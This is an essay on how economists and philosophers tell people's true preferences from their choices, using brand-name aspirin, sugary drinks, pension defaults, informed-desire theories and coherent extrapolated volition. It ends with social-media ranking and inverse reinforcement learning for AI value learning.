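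National brands such as Bayer made up 26 per cent of the headache pills bought by the average household, but only 9 per cent where the main shopper was a pharmacist. That figure may overstate pharmacists' liking for national brands, since a husband or wife sometimes does the shopping and shops sometimes run out of their own brand. Among pharmacists who lived alone, the share was 5 per cent, though there were only 22 of them. Shoppers in general also bought the cheaper store brands more often if they knew more about the ingredients. People who could identify none of the ingredients bought store brands just over 60 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 85 per cent for those who could identify all five.

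Bronnenberg and colleagues turn this gap into a measure of error by distinguishing what a shopper thinks a brand is worth from what it is really worth to her. Let Δ*p* be the extra price of the national brand, Δ*v* the extra value she believes it has, and Δ*v*\* the extra value it really has for her. She buys the national brand when Δ*v* ≥ Δ*p*, but if she were informed, she would buy it only when Δ*v*\* ≥ Δ*p*. Suppose she believes Bayer is worth $5 more than the CVS tablets, but it is really worth $1 more. The price gap is $4.30, so she buys Bayer and ends up $3.30 worse off than if she had bought the store brand.

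Her purchases depend on Δ*v*, so an observer cannot infer Δ*v*\* from them. Bronnenberg and colleagues infer it from the experts' purchases instead, which works only if the brand has the same true value for experts as for everyone else.

On that assumption, they estimate what would happen if everyone chose headache remedies as pharmacists and physicians do. At current prices, the national brands would lose half their profits on these products, and shoppers would gain the equivalent of 4 per cent of their current spending. If firms changed their prices in response, the gain would rise to 15 per cent. Bronnenberg and colleagues treat these last figures as illustrations because they depend on strong assumptions about how firms set prices.

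The experts in this study did not always favour the cheaper product more than other shoppers did. Across 241 categories of food and drink, being a chef reduced the probability of buying the national brand by only 2 per cent on average, and in 93 categories chefs were less likely than comparable shoppers to buy the store brand. Bronnenberg and colleagues conclude that misinformation explains much less of what people pay for brands of food than for brands of medicine. They picked their experts by occupation rather than by what they bought, so the selection was not circular, and the method could also have shown that ordinary shoppers were right about Bayer.

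### Knowledge or taste

The study would mislead if pharmacists differed from other people in taste as well as knowledge. Someone who doesn't care about familiar packaging will buy the store brand even if she knows little about aspirin, so her choice is no guide for people who do care.

Bronnenberg and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing shoppers who bought from the same chain in the same area and the same quarter of the year, limiting the comparison to products that matched on every physical feature Nielsen records, and adjusting for income, age and household type. Pharmacists and physicians were still 15 percentage points more likely than other shoppers to buy the store brand. Free samples at work do not seem to explain the gap, because it was 14 points among people who were not employed. Professional status does not seem to explain it either, because lawyers bought fewer store-brand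 painkillers than nurses, pharmacists or physicians did.

A further check included only shoppers who identified all five ingredients and fully agreed that store brands are "just as safe". In this group, the gap between pharmacists or physicians and everyone else fell to 3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If pharmacists had unusual tastes, some of the gap should have remained. However, saying that store brands are just as safe is close to saying one is happy to buy them. Choosing only people who agree may therefore select for similar tastes as well as similar knowledge, which makes this check less convincing.

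The researchers also looked at products outside the experts' fields. Pharmacists and physicians were no more likely than other people to buy store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda, so they are not simply thrifty. Chefs were 12 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand of these staples, as one would expect if knowledge about food makes the difference. But they were also 11 points more likely to buy store-brand headache remedies. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that some of a chef's knowledge carries over to medicine. A general indifference to brands would explain this result equally well, and it could also partly explain why chefs buy store-brand sugar.

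Bronnenberg and colleagues expect any remaining difference in taste to make their estimate of people's mistakes too low, because physicians probably care more than most people about the quality of medicine. This is plausible for quality but not for comfort, since a pharmacist may get less comfort than other people from a familiar brand.

Placebo effects are a harder case. If a woman's faith in Bayer makes it relieve her headaches better, then Bayer is worth more to her than to a pharmacist who lacks that faith. Telling her the truth could save her $4.30 but leave her with worse headaches. So pharmacists may choose correctly for themselves without showing what is best for her. Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge that painkillers are known to have placebo effects and that their model cannot account for them.

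### Dietitians and sugary drinks

In 2019, the economists Hunt Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Dmitry Taubinsky took a similar approach to sugary drinks in *Regressive Sin Taxes*. They matched Homescan purchases to a survey that included a nutrition quiz. No occupation is a good stand-in for self-control, so they measured it by asking people whether they drank sugary drinks more often than they should. Their model consumer knows as much about nutrition as dietitians and nutritionists do, and answers "not at all" to the self-control question.

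Allcott and his co-authors estimated that the average American household would consume 31 to 37 per cent less in sugary drinks if it had a dietitian's knowledge of nutrition and perfect self-control. They used this estimate to calculate the best rate for a national tax, between 1 and 2.1 cents per ounce.

The assumption about taste matters even more here than for aspirin, because the drinks have different flavours and people vary in how much they like them. Someone who never enjoyed cola may be more likely to train as a dietitian. The survey therefore asked people how much they liked various drinks, leaving health aside, and how important staying healthy was to them. Allcott and his co-authors adjusted for the answers when they compared households. The health question is particularly useful because a dietitian who cares more about health than other people do doesn't necessarily know more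 about it. But few people can say precisely how much they care about their health, and any difference the answers miss will look like an effect of knowledge.

The measure of self-control raises a separate problem, because it relies on people's answers about the same drinks whose consumption it is meant to explain. A man who drinks no cola because he dislikes it will say that he doesn't drink too much of it. If an observer counts him as self-controlled, she is partly picking her good choosers by how little they drink. The selection is only partly circular, since a man who drinks two litres a day without regret would give the same answer. Allowing for how much people like the drinks also reduces the problem. Still, this measure is less independent of consumption than a pharmacist's occupation is.

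It also lets people decide for themselves what they "should" drink. That respects their values, but two people who drink the same amount may answer differently because one has a stricter doctor.

These details matter because the tax would cost people on lower incomes more. According to *Sin Taxes*, a summary of this research from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, they drink more sugary drinks, know less about nutrition and report less self-control over these drinks. If their consumption is largely a mistake, the tax would also do them more good by discouraging it. If they drink more mainly because they like sugary drinks, or can afford few other treats, the health benefits would not make up for the cost in the same way.

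### People whom the default does not move

For many decisions there is no obvious expert to copy. A financial adviser may know a great deal about pensions, but her income and family differ from those of an employee deciding whether to join one. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, consider cases where an apparently arbitrary feature of the situation, called a frame, changes what some people choose. Their good choosers are the people who choose the same thing whatever the frame.

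In pension schemes, the frame is often the default. Suppose that 90 per cent of employees join when the employer enrols everyone and lets them leave, but only 40 per cent join when they have to sign up. Provided that the two groups of employees are otherwise alike, and nobody does the opposite of what the default suggests, the staff divide into three types:

| Type of employee | Share of staff | If enrolled by default | If they must sign up |
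|---|---|---|---|
| Always joins | 40% | In | In |
| Never joins | 10% | Out | Out |
| Follows the default | 50% | In | Out |

The 40 per cent who take the trouble to sign up would also have stayed in if the employer had enrolled them. Similarly, the 10 per cent who leave would never have signed up. These two types are the consistent choosers, and the share of them who prefer to join is:

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, or 80 per cent

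An observer can work this out without seeing the same person under both defaults. She also picks out the consistent choosers without regard to whether they want a pension, since with different figures most of them might not have wanted one.

The formula assumes that nobody defies the default. Suppose that 5 per cent of staff resent being enrolled and leave, but would have signed up if the employer had left the decision to them. The same enrolment rates of 90 and 40 per cent would then mean that 35 per cent always join and 5 per cent never do, so 87.5 per cent of the consistent choosers would prefer to join. If the number of defiant people is unknown, that share could be anywhere from 80 to 100 per cent. The formula also assumes that people who choose consistently choose what they prefer, but someone who wrongly believes that pensions are a swindle will refuse one under either default.

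Half the staff follow the default, and the 80 per cent figure does not apply to them. The share of all staff who want a pension could therefore be anywhere from 40 per cent, if none of the default-followers really wants one, to 90 per cent, if they all do. These are the two enrolment rates the observer started with, so she has not yet learned anything more precise about the staff as a whole.

To do better, as Goldin and Reck explain, she needs to know how people's preferences are related to their sensitivity to the frame. Suppose that half the staff are under 40 and half are older, and that the groups behave as follows:

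| Group | Join by default | Join by signing up | Consistent choosers | Of these, prefer to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 86% | 14% | 28% | 50% |
| 40 and over | 94% | 66% | 72% | 92% |
| All staff | 90% | 40% | 50% | 80% |

Older employees make up half the staff but almost three-quarters of the consistent choosers, so their enthusiasm for pensions pushes up the overall figure. Weighting the age groups equally lowers the estimate from 80 per cent to about 71. This correction assumes that employees who follow the default want the same things as consistent choosers of their own age. That may be wrong, because if joining or leaving takes effort, only people who care a lot will make that effort, whatever their age.

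The mix of people among the consistent choosers can also change with the default. The title of De Bresser and Knoef's (2025) article states its main point: *Different defaults affect different groups differently*. An observer who knows which employees were consistent under one pair of defaults therefore cannot assume that the same sort of people would be consistent under another.

### Ranking options without overruling anyone

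Pharmacists and consistent choosers both serve as guides to what other people want. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without such guides. Roughly, they rank option x above option y for a person only if she never chooses y when x is available. Bernheim describes this as defining welfare directly by choice, and contrasts it with trying to discover a person's well-being or underlying aims.

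Under weak assumptions, the resulting ranking contains no cycles, even when a person's choices do. For example, Jack chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. Offered all three, he must take one. If he takes x, he has chosen it when z was available, so z no longer ranks above x and the cycle is broken. Taking y or z would break the cycle in the same way. Bernheim and Rangel show that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling what a person chose.

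A drawback of Bernheim and Rangel's criterion is that it often gives no ranking. An employee who follows the default joins the pension when enrolment is the default and stays out when it isn't, so the criterion ranks neither option above the other for her. The same could happen with painkillers. Of the households in the study by Bronnenberg and colleagues that bought headache remedies more than once, 52 per cent bought both national and store brands. Price changes may explain some of this switching. But if a household switched when nothing relevant had changed, the criterion would not rank the two brands for it, whereas the comparison with pharmacists would favour the store brand.

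Bernheim and Rangel say that their criterion "lends itself to principled refinements". An observer can refine it by discarding suspect choices, such as one by an employee who misread the form. This can remove conflicts between choices and make the ranking more complete. But for the employee who follows the default, the result depends on which choice the observer discards. An observer who thinks that people enrolled by default are not paying attention will discard that choice and conclude that the employee prefers to stay out. Another may think that people fail to sign up out of laziness, discard that choice instead, and conclude that the employee prefers to join.

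Both observers bring back a normative standard, though it may be a good one. Few people would object to discarding a choice by someone who read "leave the scheme" as "join the scheme", and an observer can check for this error by asking her what she thought the form said. Laziness is harder to check for, because an employee who can't be bothered to fill in a form may be right that the pension isn't worth the trouble.

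### The rational agent inside the shopper

Most economists who correct other people's choices go further than Bernheim and Rangel. They try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call this preference purification in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that it implicitly treats each person as a rational agent with stable preferences that do not depend on context, inside a psychological shell that interferes when the agent tries to act on them. They think economists have no good reason to believe in this inner agent.

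Imagine a woman who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the canteen counter. A purifier wants to know which she truly prefers. But even if she knew everything relevant about both, paid full attention and had perfect self-control, she might still want whichever she saw first. If so, her reasoning contains no error to correct, and the purifier has no reason to expect that she has a single true preference.

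The strength of this objection depends on the kind of mistake. A shopper who thinks that Bayer contains a stronger drug than the store brand is wrong about a fact, and an observer can say so without imagining anyone inside her. The model that Bronnenberg and colleagues use also covers shoppers who pay attention to something irrelevant, such as packaging, whose "correct weight" is zero. The objection is much stronger in this second case. If a woman likes the look of the box and knows that the tablets are the same, somebody has to decide that her liking should not count. The sugary-drink study faces the objection too, since it treats a person's view of what she should drink as more truly hers than her wish for another can.

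*On the Econ within* (Hausman, 2016) replies to the three authors. An "Econ" is a nickname for the perfectly rational person of economic theory. Hausman finds three criticisms in their paper: that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that economists have little evidence of what those preferences are, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of trying to satisfy purified preferences. He questions all three and distinguishes his own view from that of the behavioural economists they attack. He treats preferences as evidence of welfare, and as good evidence when people are well informed and choosing for their own benefit. Someone who holds this view can trust a pharmacist's choice of aspirin over a layman's without claiming that the layman secretly prefers the store brand.

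In *'On the Econ within'*, their reply to Hausman, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) accept that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticised, but argue that his response still relies on an inner rational agent. Their argument is hard to defend for aspirin, where the evidence is about what the tablets contain. It is more convincing for the cake and the fruit, because to tell which choice is better evidence of the woman's welfare, we need some idea of what she would choose if the counter did not influence her.

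*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. The paper argues that a purifier needs only the structural kind, and can ask which preferences would make a person coherent without supposing that a perfect reasoner lives inside her. This avoids the strange psychology, but it doesn't tell the observer which coherent preferences to choose. The woman in the canteen would be coherent whether she always took the cake or always took the fruit.

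*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* formalizes the dispute by setting out four axioms behind the different methods and deriving an impossibility result. Two of the axioms conflict in the pension case. Consumer sovereignty means that people's own choices determine what is good for them, and normative context-independence means that what is good for them does not change with the context. The employee who follows the default joins under one form and stays out under the other. Both choices can be right for her only if what is good for her depends on the form. Otherwise, one of them was wrong, and the observer must decide which.

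## What people would choose if better informed

An observer who treats pharmacists as good choosers has to assume that what suits a pharmacist also suits everyone else. She could avoid this assumption by asking what each shopper would buy with a pharmacist's knowledge. Each shopper would then be her own good chooser, and the observer would not need a reference group. Maslow made this kind of claim when he said that anyone who could see all the consequences would choose growth. But nobody ever chooses under such conditions, so the observer must work out the choice instead of watching it, and decide which conditions count as better.

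### Harsanyi's true preferences

The economist John Harsanyi wanted a utilitarian theory that left people to settle what was good for them. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he calls this principle preference autonomy. He also thought it absurd that we should owe people as much help with utterly unreasonable wants as with reasonable ones. He therefore distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her true preferences. These are the preferences she would have if she:

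1. had all the relevant factual information,
2. always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and
3. were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

An example in a later paper, Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, needs only the first condition. Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes that it works better than medicine A. His informed preference, as Harsanyi now calls it, is for A. Harsanyi admits that nobody can observe this preference directly, but an observer can be confident of it because Ron plainly wants to recover and is wrong only about which medicine works better.

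Drug addiction is a harder case. Harsanyi says the only way to find out what is good for an addict is to ask for the addict's considered judgement. If the addict concludes that he would be better off without the drug, and shows that he means it by seeking medical help, then that is his informed preference, even if he seldom resists the urge. If he carefully concludes the opposite, the observer must accept that too.

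As with the heroin addicts who priced a future dose, an observer still has to choose whether to rely on his judgement while he craves the drug or while he does not. To apply Harsanyi's third condition, she has to decide which state is more conducive to rational choice, and that requires a normative standard.

In the later paper, Harsanyi also requires that preferences be genuine. He rules out compulsions, such as a neurotic's need to keep washing his hands, and tastes that people talk themselves into because they are fashionable. The compulsive washer may well want to stop, and if so, ignoring his compulsion respects his own wishes. The case for excluding fashionable tastes is less clear, because Harsanyi says that people acquire many preferences through conditioning and often benefit from following other people's example. An observer who rejects a taste because of its origin therefore needs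 to say which origins disqualify a taste.

Harsanyi excludes some true preferences when he adds up what is good for society. He leaves out sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if the person would still have these feelings after careful thought. He argues that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. This moral standard is separate from Harsanyi's three conditions, so he can admit that a calm and well-informed sadist truly wants to be cruel.

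But Harsanyi does not say exactly where the line falls. A tenant whose landlord cheated her may want him fined, and an observer could describe this as resentment or as a wish for justice. Harsanyi mentions the philosopher Leonard Nelson's proposal to disregard all illegitimate interests, but notes that Nelson gave no clear criterion for identifying them. He leaves the problem for another occasion.

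### Railton's ideal adviser

Information can change what a person needs as well as what she wants. A traveller in Lisbon who speaks no Portuguese would benefit from buying a phrasebook, but a fully informed version of her would know Portuguese and not need one. The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by treating the informed self as an adviser. In Railton's account, what is good for the traveller is what her informed self would want her actual self to want, given her actual situation, so the adviser would tell her to buy the phrasebook. In a review of this debate, Norlin (1995) says the adviser must understand the person's possible lives "both intellectually and imaginatively".

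Railton also held that an account of someone's good must not be "intolerably alienating" to her. The philosopher Connie Rosati objected that theories of this kind do not guarantee this. As Norlin reports, she argued that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Suppose a devout woman's adviser learns everything there is to know, loses faith as a result, and recommends a life without religion. The woman might not see why the adviser's wishes should count as her own good.

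Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that we need not feel alienated from something merely because we did not know we would like it. People happily ask locals where to eat, and parents reasonably tell children to try a food because they might like it. This reply is convincing when the information appeals to tastes a person already has. But travellers trust locals whose tastes they expect to share, and the devout woman has reason to doubt that her adviser still resembles her.

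### One adviser and many lives

Sobel had himself called the informed-self approach unworkable fifteen years before, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994). To compare all the lives a woman might lead, her adviser must know what each would be like for her. But some experiences depend on not having had others. Sobel's example is a first kiss, because someone who has already had many kisses can't find out what a kiss would be like for a person who had never kissed anyone. Mill's judges faced a milder form of this difficulty, since they had to know only two pleasures.

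Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of the argument, distinguishes two ways the adviser might gather experience. She could live the lives one after another and remember them all, but then the earlier lives would affect how she experienced the later ones. Or she could forget each life before starting the next. She would then experience each one freshly, but her judgements at different times might conflict, and she would need some way of combining them.

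Gwern replies that Sobel's argument assumes the adviser must never make a mistake, which is more than we ask of any other moral theory in practice. The summary also describes a thesis by Stephen Campbell, who proposes that the adviser compare lives in pairs and award points, as someone might rank flavours of ice cream, to produce a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. In another thesis, Anton Tupa argues that the adviser could judge a life from facts about it without taking up the point of view of the person living it.

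Allowing for mistakes makes sense if the adviser's preferences are only evidence of what is good for the woman. But on the theories Sobel attacks, those preferences are what makes something good for her. An adviser could then be mistaken only by differing from a fully informed adviser, and Sobel doubts that a fully informed adviser is possible.

A better suggestion, from a commenter on Gwern's summary, is that neither of two lives may be better if some informed versions of a person recommend one and others recommend the other. The theory would then rank fewer lives, but it would still rank them in clear cases. For example, Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage is doomed. Her adviser could warn her without having had every experience open to her.

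### The reason for idealizing

The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that desires determine what is good for a person should prefer informed desires to actual ones. He compared this to replacing a watch's battery, which people do because they want the watch to match the real time. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, they would have no such reason, because whatever the watch showed would be correct. Enoch suspected that theorists add conditions such as being informed to get answers they already believe are right, which would be close to circular selection.

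Sobel replied in 2009 that information shows people what they are choosing. A woman who wants to marry a man she imagines to be quite different from how he is does not, in a sense, want the marriage as it would really be. Sobel compares the informed self to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, in which the taster cleanses her palate between samples, is equally hungry for each and tries them in varying orders. The organisers can set these rules without knowing which flavour will win, so they aren't rigging the result.

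This is a good defence of giving people information, including information about how an experience would feel. It is a much weaker defence of other conditions, such as being calm or free of hatred, because an angry person may know exactly what she is choosing. It also depends on the adviser accurately forecasting what each option would be like. Sobel accepts that an idealization without a guarantee of such a forecast loses this justification, and that his own 1994 objection therefore remains a problem. He still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of well-being available.

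### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) extended the idea from one person to all of humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence researcher, asked what goal a future machine far more intelligent than people should have. He proposed that it work out what people would want under better conditions, and act where those wishes agreed.

He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B. Working out the volition of everyone alive requires more than correcting such guesses, and Yudkowsky lists several conditions. Most of them combine a question of fact with a value judgement:

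| Condition | Question of fact | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| We knew more | Which box holds the diamond? | Little or none in simple cases |
| We thought faster | What would Fred conclude after another week's thought? | What counts as thinking better |
| We were more the people we wished we were | What kind of person does Fred wish to be? | That this wish should overrule his other wants |
| We had grown up farther together | How would people influence one another? | Which influences are worth including |
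| Our wishes cohere | How many people want something, and how strongly? | How to weigh a strong minority against a weak majority |
| Extrapolated as we wish | Which of his desires does Fred want counted? | That he should be the one to decide this |

Yudkowsky is open about some of these judgements. He wants the machine to include social influences that make people nicer, and suggests it may leave out others, such as the most appealing trash television. He also says a strong, settled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a minor, confused one held by 60 per cent.

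The third condition treats malice differently from Harsanyi's theory. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred hates Steve and has decided to kill him, but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Fred would be horrified by his plan if his hatred faded, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Harsanyi would exclude it because it is malicious. Now suppose another man wants to kill Steve and is proud of hating him. Harsanyi's rule still excludes his wish, but Yudkowsky's third condition may not, because he does not want to hate less. The machine would then have to rely on opposition from Steve and everyone else to rule the killing out.

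Yudkowsky also tries to limit how far the machine acts on its own conclusions. It should be more cautious when a person's volition is hard to predict, contradicts itself, or would be hard to explain to her as she is now. It should also need stronger evidence to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to work out, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

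These limits partly answer Rosati's objection, because the adviser's wishes count for less as she becomes more of a stranger. But someone must still decide how quickly their weight should fall, and Yudkowsky calls his measures ad hoc. He would let the procedure revise itself to match what people want, but its programmers must choose the first version, and a different first version might have met its own standard just as easily. He also warns people not to decide for one another what they would want if better informed. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition.

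### What Twitter users read and what they endorse

Social media lets us observe the gap between manifest and true preferences on a small scale. Many platforms rank posts by predicting what a user will do, such as reply to a post or linger on it, and so treat her behaviour as a revealed preference. The user can also say whether she wants such posts. Franklin and colleagues report that developers have largely abandoned systems that use people's ratings because these systems predict behaviour less well. Worse prediction of behaviour is a weak reason to abandon ratings if the question is whether behaviour shows what people want.

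For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. *PNAS Nexus* published the study in 2025. They compared the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user with the ten most recent posts from accounts that user followed. Participants saw all these posts in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

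The differences below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that the algorithm's selection scored higher than the recent posts:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the posts | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
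| Wanting such posts (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Wanting such posts (political posts only) | −0.18 |

Earlier experiments inside Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than with posts in date order. When asked, people also slightly preferred the algorithm's posts in general, but their answers conflicted with their behaviour on politics, where they preferred the recent posts. The audit is good evidence that the algorithm does more than carry out people's decisions about whom to follow, because both sets of posts came from the same users' accounts at the same time.

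Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty posts as 1 if she wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not, and kept the top ten. These posts were happier and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's selection. But the feed became less partisan almost entirely by dropping posts from the other political side, and less hostile almost entirely by dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The new feed also did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

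The researchers had not planned this analysis, and twenty posts are a small pool, especially since the algorithm had picked about half of them. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts from the other side. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect people's stated preferences to be more tolerant than their clicks. When Milli and colleagues used hostility to the other side to break ties between posts that people wanted equally, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more posts from their own side. That rule adds a moral standard to people's preferences, as Harsanyi did when he excluded malice.

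### A model of a divided user

A platform could misread its users even if it cared only about their happiness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, even though she hopes he will take it away.

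Their model divides the user into an impulsive system 1 and a thoughtful system 2. Whenever a post appeals to system 1, she goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to leave. System 2 also decides whether to visit the platform at all. Four numbers describe her situation:

- *v* is the average value of a post to system 2 while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what she could otherwise do in that time.
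- *q* is the chance, after each post, that system 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that a post draws system 1 on to the next, which the model calls moreishness.

System 2 stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) posts and gains *v* − *W* from each. System 1 then keeps her there for an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) further posts, each of which costs her *W*. This gives:

- expected posts read = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
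- expected value to her = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected value is negative, she stays away. Suppose that *v* is 2 and *W* is 1:

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Posts read | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Still more moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

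When a user reads ten posts instead of five, the platform can't tell from this whether the value of her visit has doubled or disappeared. If it keeps making the feed harder to stop reading, she reads more and more until she suddenly quits the platform.

Moreishness is not always bad, because a gripping post may also be worth reading. If the average value of a post in this example were 2 + *p* instead of 2, she would benefit most when *p* was about 0.55. The platform would get the longest visits when *p* was about 0.9, but those visits would be worth nothing to her.

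Kleinberg and colleagues say that they treat the preferences of system 2, the thoughtful self, as the person's actual ones. Their model therefore shows how a platform can go wrong if that assumption is true, but it provides no evidence for the assumption.

### Siding with the reflective answer

Deciding whether to rely on a user's clicks or her considered answers still means deciding when she is the better chooser, even though both come from the same person. One reason to favor her answers is that they may take more into account. When she plans her evening, she can foresee that scrolling will leave her with an hour's less sleep, which she may forget once she starts. But she can also know more while scrolling. When she is laughing at a video, she knows how funny it is, which she may have underestimated when she resolved to watch none.

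A second reason is that she may want her considered answer to take priority over her clicks. If she installs software that blocks the platform after half an hour, she is acting to limit her own later clicks, much as Harsanyi's addict does by seeking help. An observer's reason for following her considered answer then comes from the user herself. A survey answer is weaker evidence of such a wish, because it requires no sacrifice and people may say what they think they ought to want. Participants in the Twitter audit gave a quick opinion on each post, which is far from the full information and careful reasoning that Harsanyi had in mind.

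Franklin and colleagues argue that a weak preference about one's preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. For example, a man may sincerely but mildly wish that he enjoyed opera more than football, yet care a great deal about football. They also cite evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones, so an observer can't assume that calm answers are more stable.

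Platforms could look for behaviour that is more deliberate than a click. Milli and colleagues mention a recommendation system by Agarwal and others that learns from when people return to a platform. This fits the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which system 2 decides whether to visit. But people also open apps out of habit, so a return visit may be as thoughtless as the scrolling that follows it.

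### Preferences as the wrong target

All these proposals try to find the right preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers who want AI to act on human values should not target preferences at all. The paper calls the usual approach "preferentist". This approach assumes that preferences represent people's values adequately, that rationality means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that an AI system serves people properly by satisfying their preferences.

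One of their objections is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a ranking of options leaves out much of what matters. Two people might prefer the same job, one because it is honest work and the other because it is prestigious. Their rankings are identical, but if the employer turned out to be cheating customers, only the first might want to leave. Values also can't always be measured on a single scale. Someone deciding whether to move abroad or care for a parent may have no common unit for comparing the two, even after learning all the facts.

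Preferences also change over time and between contexts, which makes it unclear which ones a system should satisfy. Ana, furious with her manager, might ask an AI assistant at midnight to send a letter of resignation, and by morning wish it hadn't. A system that aims to satisfy her preferences must choose between the one she has at midnight and the one she has in the morning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that it should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, which might mean drafting the letter and asking whether she would like to wait. More generally, they want each system to follow standards that suit its role, and everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate those standards.

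Harsanyi could accept part of this criticism, since he too denied that manifest preferences show what is good for people. He might add that we approve of assistants who suggest waiting because most people, on reflection, prefer them. Role standards would then be a practical way to satisfy informed preferences. This reply works for Ana's letter, but it is less convincing when people have no settled preference to discover, or when they would prefer, on reflection, an assistant that helped them cheat others.

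Negotiation better protects people who would lose a simple vote, because a standard needs their agreement too. But someone must decide who has a stake, and what to do about a participant who is badly informed or rejects every reasonable compromise. That participant can block any agreement unless the others may overrule him, in which case they need a standard for whose objections count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a critical review and a research agenda, and do not claim that it decisively proves any of its arguments.

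## Machines that infer rewards from behaviour

Developers who want a machine to act on people's preferences need a way to learn them, and one method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much an agent values it, and the machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This works for chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, but a reward function for scrambling eggs is much harder to write. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine instead watches someone scramble eggs and computes a reward function that would explain what she did.

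The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. Economists had independently developed very similar mathematics, as Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. A machine with these estimates can recommend a route nobody in the data has taken, which it couldn't do if it only copied drivers.

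Inferring rewards from a person's behaviour requires knowing how well she pursues what she values. Researchers usually assume that she is an expert, or close to one, and therefore a good chooser. In its basic form, inverse reinforcement learning includes no separate test of the demonstrator's competence, such as Dove's weighing of his chicks or the quiz Bronnenberg and colleagues gave their shoppers.

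### Means and ends

A machine can infer the wrong rewards even from a perfect expert's behaviour. Rawat and Rust show that setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the expert takes it will always fit that behaviour. Suppose a woman walks to the same bus stop every morning. Rewards set this way would imply that she simply likes walking there, and the machine would predict that she'd keep doing so after the bus company moved the stop. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify their rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them.

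*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how harmful it can be to mistake means for ends. In the simplest example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she eats them only for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

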